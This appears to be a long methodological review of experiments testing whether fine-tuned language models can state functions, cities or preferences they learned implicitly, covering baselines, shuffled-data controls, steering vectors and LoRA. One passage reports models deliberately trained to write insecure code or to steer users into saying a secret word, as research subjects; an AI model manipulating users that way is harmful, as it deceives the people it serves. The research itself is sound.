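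Treutlein and colleagues added the worked examples because fine-tuning had made the models worse at anything except printing 0 or 1. A model might answer a true-or-false question with a number. This is a common effect of narrow fine-tuning. According to *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022), after 500 steps of training on a single true-or-false task, a model answered "True" or "False" to over 99% of prompts asking for a German translation. The GPT models in the Parity experiment also trained for 500 steps.

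A model that gives invalid answers may still be able to answer correctly in another format. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) fine-tuned three models on short factual answers and then gave them general tests. On one reasoning test, the share of answers that the grading program couldn't read rose from 6% to 45%. Scores on the four tests that required written answers fell by 35 points on average, but on a multiple-choice test scored by comparing the probabilities of the options, the average drop was only 0.4 points. The tests covered different material, so the comparison isn't exact, but much of the apparent loss of ability was probably a change in how the models answered.

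The worked examples in the Parity experiment used other variables, whose values the prompt stated. An example might set a new variable to 1 and show the program printing "num_1". This shows the model the answer format without revealing the value of any hidden variable.

Help with the format can still raise scores considerably. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that models scored 5 to 16 points higher when the examples in the prompt had random answers from the correct set than when they had random English words, even though the random answers didn't show which answer went with which input.

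For the hidden bits, however, worked examples can raise a model's accuracy only to 50%. Each test has two kinds of valid answer, and a model that can give both but has no information about the variable's value will be right half the time. To score higher, it needs some information about the values.

Treutlein and colleagues also corrected for invalid answers in their overall comparisons by rescaling the probabilities of the valid answers to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the right value 36% of the time, the wrong value 24% and an invalid answer 40%. Its raw score of 36% looks worse than a coin toss, but after rescaling it is 36/60, or 60%.

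The swapped-name baseline changes too. If v is the share of valid answers, the baseline is v/2 before rescaling (30% in this example) and 50% afterwards. With s as the rescaled score, the raw score is vs, and its lead over the baseline is

vs − v/2 = v(s − ½)

Rescaling therefore can't turn a score below the baseline into one above it, but it does increase any lead, here from 6 points to 10. It also made the comparison between fine-tuning and putting examples in the prompt fairer. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 usually gave valid answers but had not worked out the values, so it scored about 50%. A fine-tuned model that knew some of the values could have had a lower raw score if more of its answers were invalid.

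By the same formula, nearly all of GPT-4's answers must have been valid, because its baseline was close to 50%. GPT-3.5's baseline was lower on some tests, so part of GPT-4's lead in raw scores came from getting the format right. GPT-4 still did better after rescaling, although it was no better at the training task.

Rescaling has the same weakness as leaving out refusals in the Locations experiment. If a model gave valid answers only for the four variables it had learned, its rescaled score over all eight would be 100%. Rescaling also makes results noisier when valid answers are rare, because the researchers sampled only ten answers to each prompt.

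### Changing the cues and keeping the model fixed

An experimenter can find out how much a prompt contributes by asking the same trained model the same question in several ways. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, did this for a different kind of hidden fact. They used a steering vector to inject a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked the model whether a concept had been injected. They combined four ways of describing the injection with six background texts, including one of meaningless filler, and tested each combination with and without an injection.

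Accuracy ranged from 50.1%, which is no better than chance, to 84% with a vague description and the meaningless filler. When the description was accurate, filler did little, but a text explaining how a model might detect an injection raised the rate of "yes" answers after an injection from 0.3% to 39.9%. Without an injection, the rate rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%, so the text did more than make "yes" more likely in general. With a poetic text, by contrast, the model gave "yes" a probability of 47% even without an injection.

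Cues that help one model can hurt another's performance. The explanatory text lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a similar experiment with seven prompts, in which hints led to more false alarms and fewer correct detections in both models tested.

Researchers could run the same kind of test on the Mixture models without new training. Each function belongs to four of the ten pairs, so 8 of the 20 GPT-3.5 models were trained on it and 12 were not. Let h be how often models tick a function they were trained on, and f how often they tick one they weren't. Researchers could then compare the original prompt with one that asks for exactly two functions, one that replaces the redacted examples with filler, and one that lists no options.

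A cue that raises h and f equally has only made the models tick more options. If the gap between h and f widens, the cue has helped the models express something they learned, because a prompt shared by every model can't reveal which pair a particular model trained on.

This comparison wouldn't work for the number of functions, which was the same for every model. The researchers could instead tell the models that there were three functions and ask them to choose all that apply. A model that had learned there were two should follow this false hint less often than the untrained model. But models trained on three functions would be a better control, since fine-tuning might make a model less responsive to any hint.

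## Functions in Gemma 3: what a correct definition says about the weights

OpenAI's fine-tuning service let Treutlein and colleagues read GPT-3.5's answers but not its weights. Wang and colleagues repeated the Functions and Locations experiments on Gemma 3 12B, an open model, so they could look at what training had changed. Gemma's ability to describe a function depended on which part of the model they trained, and very different changes inside the model could lead to the same correct description.

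### LoRA and steering vectors

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each token separately. Most of the computation is multiplying vectors by large matrices of weights.

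LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. For an input x, the output becomes

Wx + (α/r) BAx

where α is a fixed scaling factor and r, the rank, sets how thin the added matrices are. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. LoRA with r = 64, the rank Wang and colleagues used, would train only 512,000. With r = 1 it would train 8,000.

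In rank-1 LoRA, A has a single row, so Ax is a number, and B is a single column. LoRA therefore always adds a multiple of the same vector, B, and the input determines only the multiple. If the multiple hardly varies, LoRA is in effect a steering vector.

At rank 64, LoRA could add vectors in many directions, but it mostly used one. Wang and colleagues recorded what a trained LoRA added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson and Trafalgar. They compared all 780 pairs of these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Nearly all values were close to 1 or −1.

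### One layer worked where all layers failed

Wang and colleagues trained LoRA either on three MLP matrices in every layer or on one MLP matrix in a single layer. When they trained every layer, Gemma's scores on questions about functions and cities were negligible. When they trained a single layer, Gemma did well on the function 3x + 2 for a range of early and middle layers, and best at layer 2. It had some success on a code that stood for Tokyo when the trained layer was 14, 15 or 16.

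Gemma 3 can describe at least one function it learned from examples, 3x + 2, but someone who had tried only the first method would have concluded that it can't describe such functions. Wang and colleagues think that training a single layer probably helps by preventing overfitting to the training examples.

The single-layer successes should be discounted somewhat. Wang and colleagues picked the best layer by its score on the test questions, which favours layers that scored well by chance. This matters little for 3x + 2, where many layers worked, but more for Tokyo, where only three did. They also counted an answer as correct if the model's most likely next token was correct. One token can't contain a whole definition of 3x + 2, so this test was less demanding than the one used for GPT-3.5.

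Training every layer doesn't always prevent a model from describing what it learned. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models to take risks, to write insecure code, or to steer a user into saying a secret word. The risk-taking models always described themselves correctly when asked, whether all layers or only one had been trained. The insecure-code models did so 82% of the time with all layers trained and 85% with the best single layer. In the two versions of the secret-word task, training all layers gave higher rates (72% against 66%, and 68% against 56%). These results may differ from those for Gemma 3 because a habit such as taking risks isn't tied to a code name.

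How long training lasts can also decide the outcome. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment of Plunkett and colleagues on Qwen3 models, with 100 invented characters whose choices depended on five hidden weights. They trained LoRA on all layers and saved copies of the 32-billion-parameter model along the way:

| Correlation between | Checkpoint 1,000 | Checkpoint 3,000 |
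| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden weights and the model's choices | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| The model's choices and its reported weights | 0.25 | 0.83 |

At checkpoint 1,000, the model chose well but seemed unable to report its preferences. After more of the same training, it could report them. Other settings also affected the model's ability to report its preferences. Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 training configurations on two sizes of Gemma 4. In every run where the model chose well, the correlation between its choices and its reports was either at least 0.8 or at most 0.3. All the high correlations came from the 31-billion-parameter model, but some runs of that model had low correlations.

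The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 never learned to report its preferences well when they trained all 40 of its layers. Its reports were much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, and poor when they trained only later ones. They suggest that a model can state a preference only if training stores it early enough in the network for the model's existing verbalization mechanisms to use it. This might also explain why training all layers failed in Gemma 3. When training can change any layer, it may store what the model learns too late in the network to be used for anything except predicting outputs.

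The poor reports at early checkpoints were partly a result of how Atkinson and colleagues asked for them. When the 32-billion-parameter model could reason before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. It may have generated hypothetical choices and inferred the weights from them. This would be a version of what Singh and colleagues call self-simulation, in which a model works out what it would answer and infers the requested property from that answer.

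### Different vectors for the same function

Wang and colleagues also ran a version without LoRA. They left all of Gemma's weights unchanged and trained a single steering vector, which they added only at the tokens of the code name. Once the vector made the model predict the function's outputs, the model could also answer questions about the function.

This is strong evidence about where the answers come from, because everything the model learned about the name has to be in that one vector. The rest of the model, including its tendencies when answering questions, is exactly as it was before training. A memorized table of inputs and outputs is also less plausible, since no later layer was trained to look things up in one.

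The trained vectors had very low cosine similarity to the vector one would expect, which is the model's activations for a plain name such as `divide_by_four`, averaged over many uses, minus its activations for the code name. Adding this difference should make the model treat the code name like the plain one, and it worked well in early layers. Five training runs on the same function, differing only in their seeds, also produced vectors with low similarity to one another.

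That doesn't necessarily mean that the five runs learned different things. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show why. For small changes, adding a vector v to a layer changes the model's output by approximately Jv, where J is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output is to that layer. If some other vector u has no effect on the output (Ju = 0), then

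J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

so v and v + u do the same thing while pointing in different directions. No test of the model's answers can tell them apart.

The way Wang and colleagues trained their vectors makes such differences likely. Each vector started in a random direction with length 1, and they used no weight decay, a common technique that would have gradually shrunk the parts that do nothing. Suppose that two trained vectors consist of the same useful part s plus random leftovers of equal length, r₁ and r₂. In thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so the cosine similarity of the two vectors is about

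|s|² / (|s|² + |r|²)

If the leftovers are twice as long as the useful part, the similarity is only 0.2, even though both runs learned exactly the same thing.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are less convincing than their algebra. They derived steering vectors for traits such as formality and sentiment in two ways. The two vectors for each trait had similarities between −0.54 and 0.32 but affected the text about equally. However, when two roughly opposite vectors lead to similar sentiment scores, neither may have changed the sentiment much.

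The five vectors could still work differently. One might encode 3x + 2 as a rule, while another happens to produce the right answers on the questions asked. Comparing their effects on later layers would help, because differences that don't influence the output should fade there, while those that do should remain. Without that comparison, five correct answers from five runs show that training reliably produces the right answer, but not that it does so in the same way each time.

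### Linking a name to a concept

Wang and colleagues propose a "fuzzy hypothesis" to explain these results. They suggest that the original model already represents the function or city, and that other parts of the model already use that representation for many purposes, so training only has to find a vector that activates it.

The commenter on *Connecting the Dots* who pointed to x − 176 had suggested much the same a year earlier, and had also proposed where in the network each step would happen. The earliest layers would detect the code name, slightly later layers would represent the concept of x − 176, and the remaining layers would use that concept to make inferences and produce the answer. Fine-tuning would add only the link from the code name to the concept.

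The best evidence for this account is that the obvious vector worked in early layers. That vector is made only of the model's own activations, so the original model must already contain what it needs to answer questions about the function. The best layer for 3x + 2 was layer 2, which also fits this account because nearly the whole network comes after it.

But the evidence that training finds the same representation is weaker. The trained vectors didn't resemble the obvious one, and Wang and colleagues couldn't interpret the vector they extracted from the LoRA for Tokyo. The tokens closest to it were fragments such as "URI" and "engender", with no apparent connection to Japan. The same method worked much better on a model trained to play safe, where the closest tokens included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

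The hypothesis also explains successes more easily than failures. GPT-3.5 surely had a concept of x + 5 and learned to predict the function's outputs, but it could not define the function. If every function that a model can discuss counts as an existing concept, the hypothesis gives no reason to expect x − 1 to succeed and x + 5 to fail. It fits better with the results for the invented board game that Ryd and colleagues taught to two models, since neither model had a concept of the game beforehand or could state its rules afterward.

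If the account is right, every correct definition depends on prior knowledge. In the problem of the popular answer, a model that says Paris for every code gets the answer itself from prior knowledge. A model that defines a name as x + 883 gets only the vocabulary that way. It already knew what addition is and how to write it in Python, but it could not have known that this name goes with 883. Picking the right number from the 2,001 whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000 takes about 11 bits of information, the equivalent of 11 yes-or-no questions, and nearly all of that information had to come from the training data.

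To test whether an answer relies on prior knowledge for more than its vocabulary, an experimenter can change the hidden value and train the model again, as in the comparison between 0.7 and 0.8 coins. The answer will change with the data only if it relies on prior knowledge for vocabulary alone.

On this account, "learned structure" means only that the model learned which function a name stands for, not what functions are or how to compute this one. The commenter doubted that "reasoning" was the right word for this, but it meets Treutlein and colleagues' definition because a link from a name to a function is one piece of their hidden state z.

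To show that fine-tuning had built a new concept, the researchers would need a different experiment, with functions that the original model can't apply or discuss even when the prompt states the definition. If the model defined those functions correctly after fine-tuning on inputs and outputs, an existing concept could not explain the result.

### Definitions and predictions that disagree

If predictions and definitions both came from one link between name and concept, they should usually be right or wrong together. When someone asked about this in the discussion of *Connecting the Dots*, one of the researchers checked and found a weak correlation of about 0.16 between correct definitions and accurate predictions. Differences in prediction accuracy account for less than 3% of the variation in definition scores (0.16² ≈ 0.026).

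This figure probably understates the connection. The definition scores are noisy because they come from small samples of answers and include failures unrelated to the function, such as replies in the style of a Python interpreter. Prediction accuracy also can't correlate strongly with anything if it is about the same for most functions.

The researcher then looked more closely at one model that had learned 1.75x. Outside the training range, 82% of its predictions were correct. Its mistakes there looked more like noise or calculation errors than consistent use of a wrong multiplier. Of its 21 wrong definitions, 11 were usable formulas, and all 11 multiplied the input by a constant, with nothing added. The constants were 1.5, 2, 2.8, 3.5, 7, 15.23 and 15.72, some more than once.

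The model had apparently learned the form of the function in a way it could state, but not the multiplier, even though its predictions required it. The researcher confirmed that the predictions matched the true function much better than they matched the model's own definitions. If the model had used a multiplier of 3.5 in its predictions, every output would have been twice the correct value. This is one function in one model, chosen because its predictions were imperfect, so it can't show how common such disagreement is.

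In the coloured-grid puzzles of Beger and colleagues, the models' outputs usually matched their stated rules. But each model gave the rule and the grid for the same puzzle, with the examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5 gave its predictions and definitions in response to separate prompts, with no examples and no opportunity to make them consistent.

A model's stated rule can also disagree with its predictions when the examples are in the prompt. In *Beyond Prediction*, four models received 100 or 200 labeled examples, chosen so that only one rule could fit them. The models often labeled new cases accurately but stated the wrong rule, usually by including attributes that made no difference. Training them on both labeling and stating the rule made the stated rules much better without harming the predictions.

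### Looking for a shared cause

Agreement between a model's statements and its behaviour would not show where the statements come from, because prior knowledge can produce both. Atkinson and colleagues found that most of their Qwen3 models reported their preferences more accurately than chance before any fine-tuning, presumably because the same common sense shaped the choices and the reports. They therefore looked for evidence that the choices and reports share a cause inside the model.

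They began with the two checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model, the earlier one, which reported poorly, and the later one, which reported well. On top of each, they trained a small additional LoRA on the same data, the choices of one new character. They repeated this for other characters and kept the 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the later checkpoint reported accurately.

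Next they estimated how much each part of the small LoRA contributed to the model's choices and, separately, to its reports. To do this, they scaled the LoRA up from zero to full strength in steps and tracked the effect on the output. If the model uses the same stored information for both, the two sets of contributions should be similar. The average cosine similarity between them was 0.34 for the good reporters and 0.08 for the poor ones. In the good reporters, both sets peaked at layer 38. In the poor ones, the contributions to reports also peaked at layer 38, but those to choices peaked at layer 49.

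These contributions are estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues also intervened directly. They switched on only the matrices that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The poor reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many matrices as the good reporters to recover the same share of the LoRA's effect.

The method can't yet show whether an individual model is a good or poor reporter. The similarity scores had standard deviations of 0.26 for good reporters and 0.10 for poor ones. If each group's scores followed a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would misclassify about 31% of the good reporters and 10% of the poor ones.

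The comparison is also confounded because all the good reporters were built on one checkpoint and all the poor ones on the other. Some of the difference may come from the later checkpoint's extra training rather than from reporting itself. Atkinson and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing 100 characters within the earlier checkpoint. Characters whose preferences the model reported more accurately tended to have higher similarity scores, but the correlation was only 0.197, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.375.

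Some models that gave good reports had low similarity scores. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are accurate but come from a separate mechanism. Morris and Plunkett had warned about this possibility, and comparing answers alone could not detect it.

A similar intervention could help with the arithmetic functions, but it would require an open model. Some of GPT-3.5's correct definitions of x − 1 may have come from a tendency to write `n - 1` in code. In an open model that also defined x − 1 correctly, researchers could find and switch off the trained weights that the model needs to predict the function's outputs. If the model still wrote x − 1 as the definition, the definition would not depend on those weights, and the tendency to write `n - 1` would be one of the explanations left to test.

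## Shuffled data and predictors that cannot see inside the model

Researchers who can't switch off a model's weights can still compare its correct definitions with the answers given by a second model trained on shuffled data, or by an outside predictor.

### Three procedures called shuffling

Researchers use the word "shuffling" for three different procedures:

| What the experimenter shuffles | What this controls for | What could still lead to a correct answer |
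| --- | --- | --- |
| Names in the questions, after fine-tuning | Answers the model gives whatever the name | Partial knowledge, such as the type of output |
| Outputs in the training data, before fine-tuning | Side effects of training, such as a new habit of answering in code | Anything the shuffled outputs still reveal about a name |
| Labels for a classifier or for examples in a prompt | Success that comes from the meaning of the text | The answer format and the most common label |

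For their main baseline, Treutlein and colleagues changed only the name in the question and used a model trained on intact data. They describe this baseline as using "randomly shuffled prompts", which could give the impression that they shuffled the training data.

None of the function-learning experiments discussed so far appears to include a model fine-tuned on permuted outputs. Treutlein and colleagues relied on swapped names and the untrained model, while Wang and colleagues and Plunkett and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with untrained ones. The closest is the toolkit that pairs "add 18" with a control that adds a random number, but it draws new outputs instead of permuting the real ones.

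A model can still learn a good deal from shuffled data. *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) uses this to sort the words in training answers. Shuffling which answer goes with which input leaves stock phrases as predictable as before but makes the words that depend on the input less predictable. A model fine-tuned on shuffled function outputs would likewise learn the format of the task and get used to the strange names.

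### What a shuffle leaves of the nineteen functions

Of the nineteen arithmetic functions, fifteen return whole numbers, two return True or False, and two return decimals. Suppose a guesser knows the list of functions and the output type for each name, and picks at random among the functions of that type. The average score is

(15 × 1/15 + 2 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/2) / 19 = 3/19 ≈ 15.8%

A guesser who doesn't know the type scores 1/19, or 5.3%, on average. A guesser who knows the type gets one answer right per type on average, however many functions the type contains. As with the five hidden cities, favouring popular answers doesn't raise the average.

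The swapped-name baseline for the guesser who knows the output type is still only about 5%, so this guesser would score three times the baseline without identifying any function. Swapping names only between functions with the same output type would raise the baseline to 3/19 and require no new fine-tuning.

GPT-3.5 probably had more information about each function than its output type. If a guesser has only the type, its scores on the fifteen whole-number functions can add up to at most 100%. GPT-3.5 scored about 65% on x − 1, which would leave a guesser at most 35 points for the other fourteen, but GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions. The evidence is weaker for the four functions with other output types, because a guesser would be right about them half the time.

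A shuffled-data control could keep or remove the clue about type, depending on how the experimenter permutes the outputs:

| How the experimenter permutes the outputs | What each name still reveals | Best average score from that alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within each function | Type, range and frequency of the outputs | About 18/19 |
| Among functions of the same type | Type | 3/19 |
| Among all functions | Nothing | 1/19 |

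Permuting within a function means keeping all the outputs of `kwoats` but assigning them to its inputs at random, so that −75 might go with 12 instead of −19. The shuffled data still contain much more information than the output type. The inputs run from −99 to 98, so the outputs of x − 1 run from −100 to 97 and those of x + 5 from −94 to 103. The seventeen functions with numerical outputs all have different ranges, so someone with the list of functions could, with enough effort, identify all seventeen from the shuffled data. They would have to guess only between the two True-or-False functions, which both return True about half the time.

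GPT-3.5 is unlikely to have identified x − 1 this way, because it would have needed to detect exactly where the outputs stop. It could have identified x mod 2 much more easily, because the outputs are all 0 or 1. If a model still wrote x mod 2 after this kind of shuffle, a correct definition from the intact data would not show that it had learned which inputs give 1.

Permuting within each function is therefore the strictest of the three controls. A model that beats it must be using the link between particular inputs and their outputs. But this control may be too strict for some purposes, because a model that infers x mod 2 from a long run of zeros and ones has still learned something from its training data. Running all three versions would show how much of the score depends on the type, the range and the rule.

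Permuting each function once matches the original data better than shuffling individual examples, because the permuted data differ from the original mainly in lacking a rule. In the original data, each input appeared with the same output about 13 times. A single permutation preserves this consistency, so the model can still memorize 198 pairs for each name. Shuffling individual examples pairs the same input with many different outputs, so the model can learn only how common each output is. The experimenter would also have to leave out or recompute the sums and compositions, which would otherwise reveal the true outputs.

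### Labels made from a model's own activations

Testing with shuffled labels takes much less compute, because it requires no fine-tuning of the language model. Singh and colleagues used it to re-examine an experiment on whether models can report their own activations. In that experiment, a model reads short descriptions of actions, some of them unethical. The experimenters train a classifier to recognise the unethical ones from the model's activations, then divide the classifier's scores into two groups, which become the labels. They then give the model several labeled descriptions in its prompt and have it label a new one.

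Correct labels alone don't show that the model can read its own activations, because the labels largely follow right and wrong and the model could work them out from the text. Singh and colleagues therefore permuted the ethical judgments at random before training the classifier. The new labels still came from the model's activations, but they no longer matched anything obvious in the descriptions. With this shuffle, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell to near the majority-class rate, the score from always giving the more common label. Llama 3.1 70B and a Qwen model gave similar results.

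In another version of the experiment, the labels came from the direction in which the activations varied most, so there were no human judgments to permute. Singh and colleagues instead used outside predictors, which were simple classifiers trained on the word vectors that the model's first layer takes as input. These classifiers matched or beat the language models.

They got the same result for a study in which models had to predict how strongly they would hold to a fact when the prompt contradicted it. The outside classifiers saw only two words from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome". They chose the correct label out of three 50% to 57% of the time, compared with 42% to 54% for the language models.

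Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the language models used the same cues as the classifiers. Singh and colleagues claim only that the original results don't require access to internal states, and they leave open whether a better version of the experiment could produce results that do. A classifier trained on shuffled judgments may pick out a direction that plays little part in the model's processing, which could make the labels harder to learn even for a model with some access to its activations.

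Shuffling doesn't always reduce accuracy to zero, either. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) tested small models on ten examples with permuted answers. When the task was to pick the alphabetically first of three words, a model with 0.13 billion parameters was still right 4.4% of the time, and one with 1 billion parameters was right 16.6% of the time. Researchers therefore have to measure the shuffled score for the model they are testing.

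A random control can also expose an effect unrelated to the quantity under study. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) tested whether four models could deliberately change their own activations. Each model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and received a score after each turn. In one condition, the score was higher when a sentiment classifier rated the activations as more positive. In another it was higher when the classifier rated them as more negative, and in a third it was random.

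In the middle layer, the activations became more positive over the session in all three conditions, so the first condition alone would have looked like successful control. Aoki and colleagues found statistically significant differences between conditions in some settings, but these were small and varied between models and datasets.

### Which tests of introspection apply to a learned function

Singh and colleagues propose two conditions that an experiment must meet to establish introspection:

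1. Privileged access: the model's report must depend on internal states, and cues in the input must not be enough to produce it.
2. Second-order computation: the model must represent something about its own processing, instead of just producing a correct answer by ordinary processing.

They illustrate the second condition with a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity exceeds a threshold. Its reports could be reliable even though nothing in it represents its activations as such. In a related experiment, they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept, without changing any activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought anyway, so the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

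Part of the first condition applies to stating a learned function: the question must not give away the answer. This is why format leaks matter. Random names help a great deal, because nothing in the letters of `kwoats` suggests division by four. A classifier given only the question would have no basis for choosing among the nineteen functions.

Stricter definitions of privileged access don't apply to learned functions. *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* defines introspection as access to facts about the model that can't be derived from its training data. Knowledge of a learned function doesn't meet this definition, because anyone with the input-output pairs could work out the function.

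It would probably also fail the test that Song, Lederman and colleagues propose in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, which requires the model's method to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with as little computation. A third party could ask the fine-tuned model for a few outputs and fit a formula to them. This would have worked better for the function 1.75x, because GPT-3.5 predicted the function's outputs well but defined it incorrectly.

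The second condition doesn't apply to the claim that `kwoats` divides by four, because that claim is about `kwoats` and not the model's processing. It does apply to the conclusion that a model has observed how it makes decisions. Singh and colleagues call the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature, but they share the worry that fine-tuning may only have stored a description of the preferences. For a learned function, retrieving a stored description would be enough, as long as the description came from the training examples.

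### Predictions averaged from other models

General knowledge about AI systems can make a model's self-description accurate, and fine-tuning can make it more accurate without adding self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own measured behaviour, then asked them to predict how they would behave on DiscrimEval, a test for demographic bias in decisions. The predictions correlated better with the models' behaviour after fine-tuning than before.

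For comparison, they also predicted each model's behaviour by averaging the measured behaviour of other models. These predictions also improved for three of the four models, because fine-tuning had made those three behave more typically. The table gives the changes in correlation.

| Model | Self-report | Average of other models | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.218 | +0.126 | +0.092 |
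| Gemma 4 31B | +0.408 | +0.119 | +0.289 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.113 | +0.049 | +0.065 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.040 | −0.095 | +0.135 |

More than half of Llama's improvement could therefore come from its behaviour becoming more typical. But the difference is positive for all four models, so some of the gain may be genuine self-knowledge. The subtraction is rough, since a generic self-description may not gain exactly as much as the average does. The gains were also narrow, with no consistent improvement on tests of capability or of giving in to pushback.

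Another problem is that fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour changes that behaviour, so the record goes out of date. Blandfort and Pawar checked this for a different behaviour by measuring it again after training. Qwen's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour, which suggests that it was partly describing the old one. Llama's correlated at 0.74 with the old and 0.93 with the new. Memorization is a harder explanation to support for Llama, because it was trained only on records of its old behaviour.

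The average of other models is a useful comparison only if models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a model's behaviour is specific to it as

1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between its behaviour and the average of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The result is about 0.04 for capability, because models mostly find the same subjects hard, so a model could hardly show self-knowledge there even if it had it. For the most distinctive behaviours it is about 0.97.

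Randomly named functions are at the favourable end of this scale. If each training run assigns names to functions at random, knowing what `kwoats` means in one run doesn't help predict what it means in another, so r is about zero and nearly everything there is to know is specific to the run. This is the main reason Blandfort and Pawar's results don't carry over to learned functions. They do carry over to any part of the answer that is the same in every run, such as the number of functions in the Mixture experiment.

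Some outside predictors have more information than this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first from records of that behaviour. The first model did better, which suggests that it had access to information the records did not contain. The overview calls the evidence on such access mixed. A second model trained on the outputs of `kwoats` would be a poor control for function learning because it could learn the function too, so its success would not show whether the first model had guessed.

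### Fifty random labels

Random answers rule out general knowledge as an explanation, but not a simple association between a prompt and its answer. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions from a public collection. Instead of real answers, the model learned to give labels chosen at random from a set of 50, as either the first or second word of its response. They then asked it questions it had not trained on, such as what its first word would likely be, and allowed it to output only the 50 labels.

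After fine-tuning, the model predicted its labels better than before. An outside predictor without the training data would be right about 2% of the time if the labels were equally common, so guessing popular answers does not explain the result well. But restricting the model to 50 labels also removed most of the ways it could fail. It could not refuse, answer the original question or describe its uncertainty, and even a slight preference for the trained label could decide the answer.

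Naphade and colleagues explain the result by association: the model learns to link a prompt with a label, then gives the same label when asked about that prompt. It could do this without representing the label as something it is going to say. The researchers could test this explanation by keeping the prompt and asking for something else, such as a word the model would never use in reply. If the model still gave the trained label, its answer would depend on the prompt and not on the question. Counting how often the model gives the first-word label when asked for the second word would also help.

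This kind of association can't explain a correct definition of `kwoats`. During training, the name and an input were followed by an output such as −19, never by the definition `n // 4`. A model that repeated what had followed the name would answer with a number. To give a definition, the model has to connect the outputs with something it never saw next to the name. This is also true if training only links the name to an existing concept, as Wang and colleagues propose.

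Naphade and colleagues also report evidence against a purely generic explanation. They asked eleven models to predict features of their own responses, such as a particular word, and had other models predict the same features. On average, models predicted themselves better than others predicted them (p = 0.021). Blandfort and Pawar found almost no such advantage when models predicted how often they would behave in a certain way. A model's predictions correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models.

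The two results may be compatible, because predicting a single response and predicting a general tendency seem to be different abilities. When Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict features of single responses, its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its general tendencies hardly changed, going from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that information about a single response is present in the activations that produce it, while a general tendency is not represented in any one place.

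If ordinary fine-tuning works like the single vector that Wang and colleagues added at a function's name, information about the function is available whenever the name appears. That would make the function's definition easier to state than a tendency spread over many situations, even though the function covers many inputs.

### Reports that change during training

A predictor that sees only the question gives the same prediction however long the model trains, so it can't explain why the self-reports in the experiment by Atkinson and colleagues improved so much between two checkpoints of the same model.

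Their smaller models, Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned to make the right choices, but the weights they reported correlated negatively with the weights they used. Atkinson and colleagues have no explanation for this. Guessing is an unlikely cause because the hidden weights were random, so reports based on common sense or habit should average a correlation of about zero over 100 characters. A clearly negative average means that the reports depended on what the models had learned, but in the wrong direction.

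Counting only correct statements would miss this, but a shuffled-data control could reveal it. A model trained on random choices should have a correlation near zero, so a model with a correlation well below zero has learned something it is misreporting.

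## Training runs, margins and the weight of a correct statement

Controls and baselines estimate how often a model would make a correct statement without having learned the function. The likelihood ratio turns that rate into a weight:

likelihood ratio = P(statement | learned) / P(statement | not learned)

The odds that the model had learned the function, given the statement, are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. The table shows this calculation for three cases from *Connecting the Dots*, with assumed figures marked by an asterisk.

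| Statement | Rate after training | Rate by guessing | Likelihood ratio | Chance the model learned it, from even odds | The same, from odds of 10 to 1 against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | 56% | 30%* | 1.9 | 65% | 16% |
| x − 1 | 65% | 1/19 | 12 | 93% | 55% |
| x + 883 | 50%* | 1/2,001* | 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

The 56% is an average over all five hidden cities, not the figure for Paris alone. The 1/2,001 is the chance of a correct guess by someone who knows that the function adds a whole number between −1,000 and 1,000 and considers each one equally likely.

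Specific, unlikely answers are stronger evidence than high scores on likely ones. If a model would guess Paris 30% of the time, the ratio of success rate to guess rate can't exceed 3.3, even for a model that names Paris every time. A model that states x + 883 only once in twenty tries still has a ratio of about 100, because that answer is so rarely guessed.

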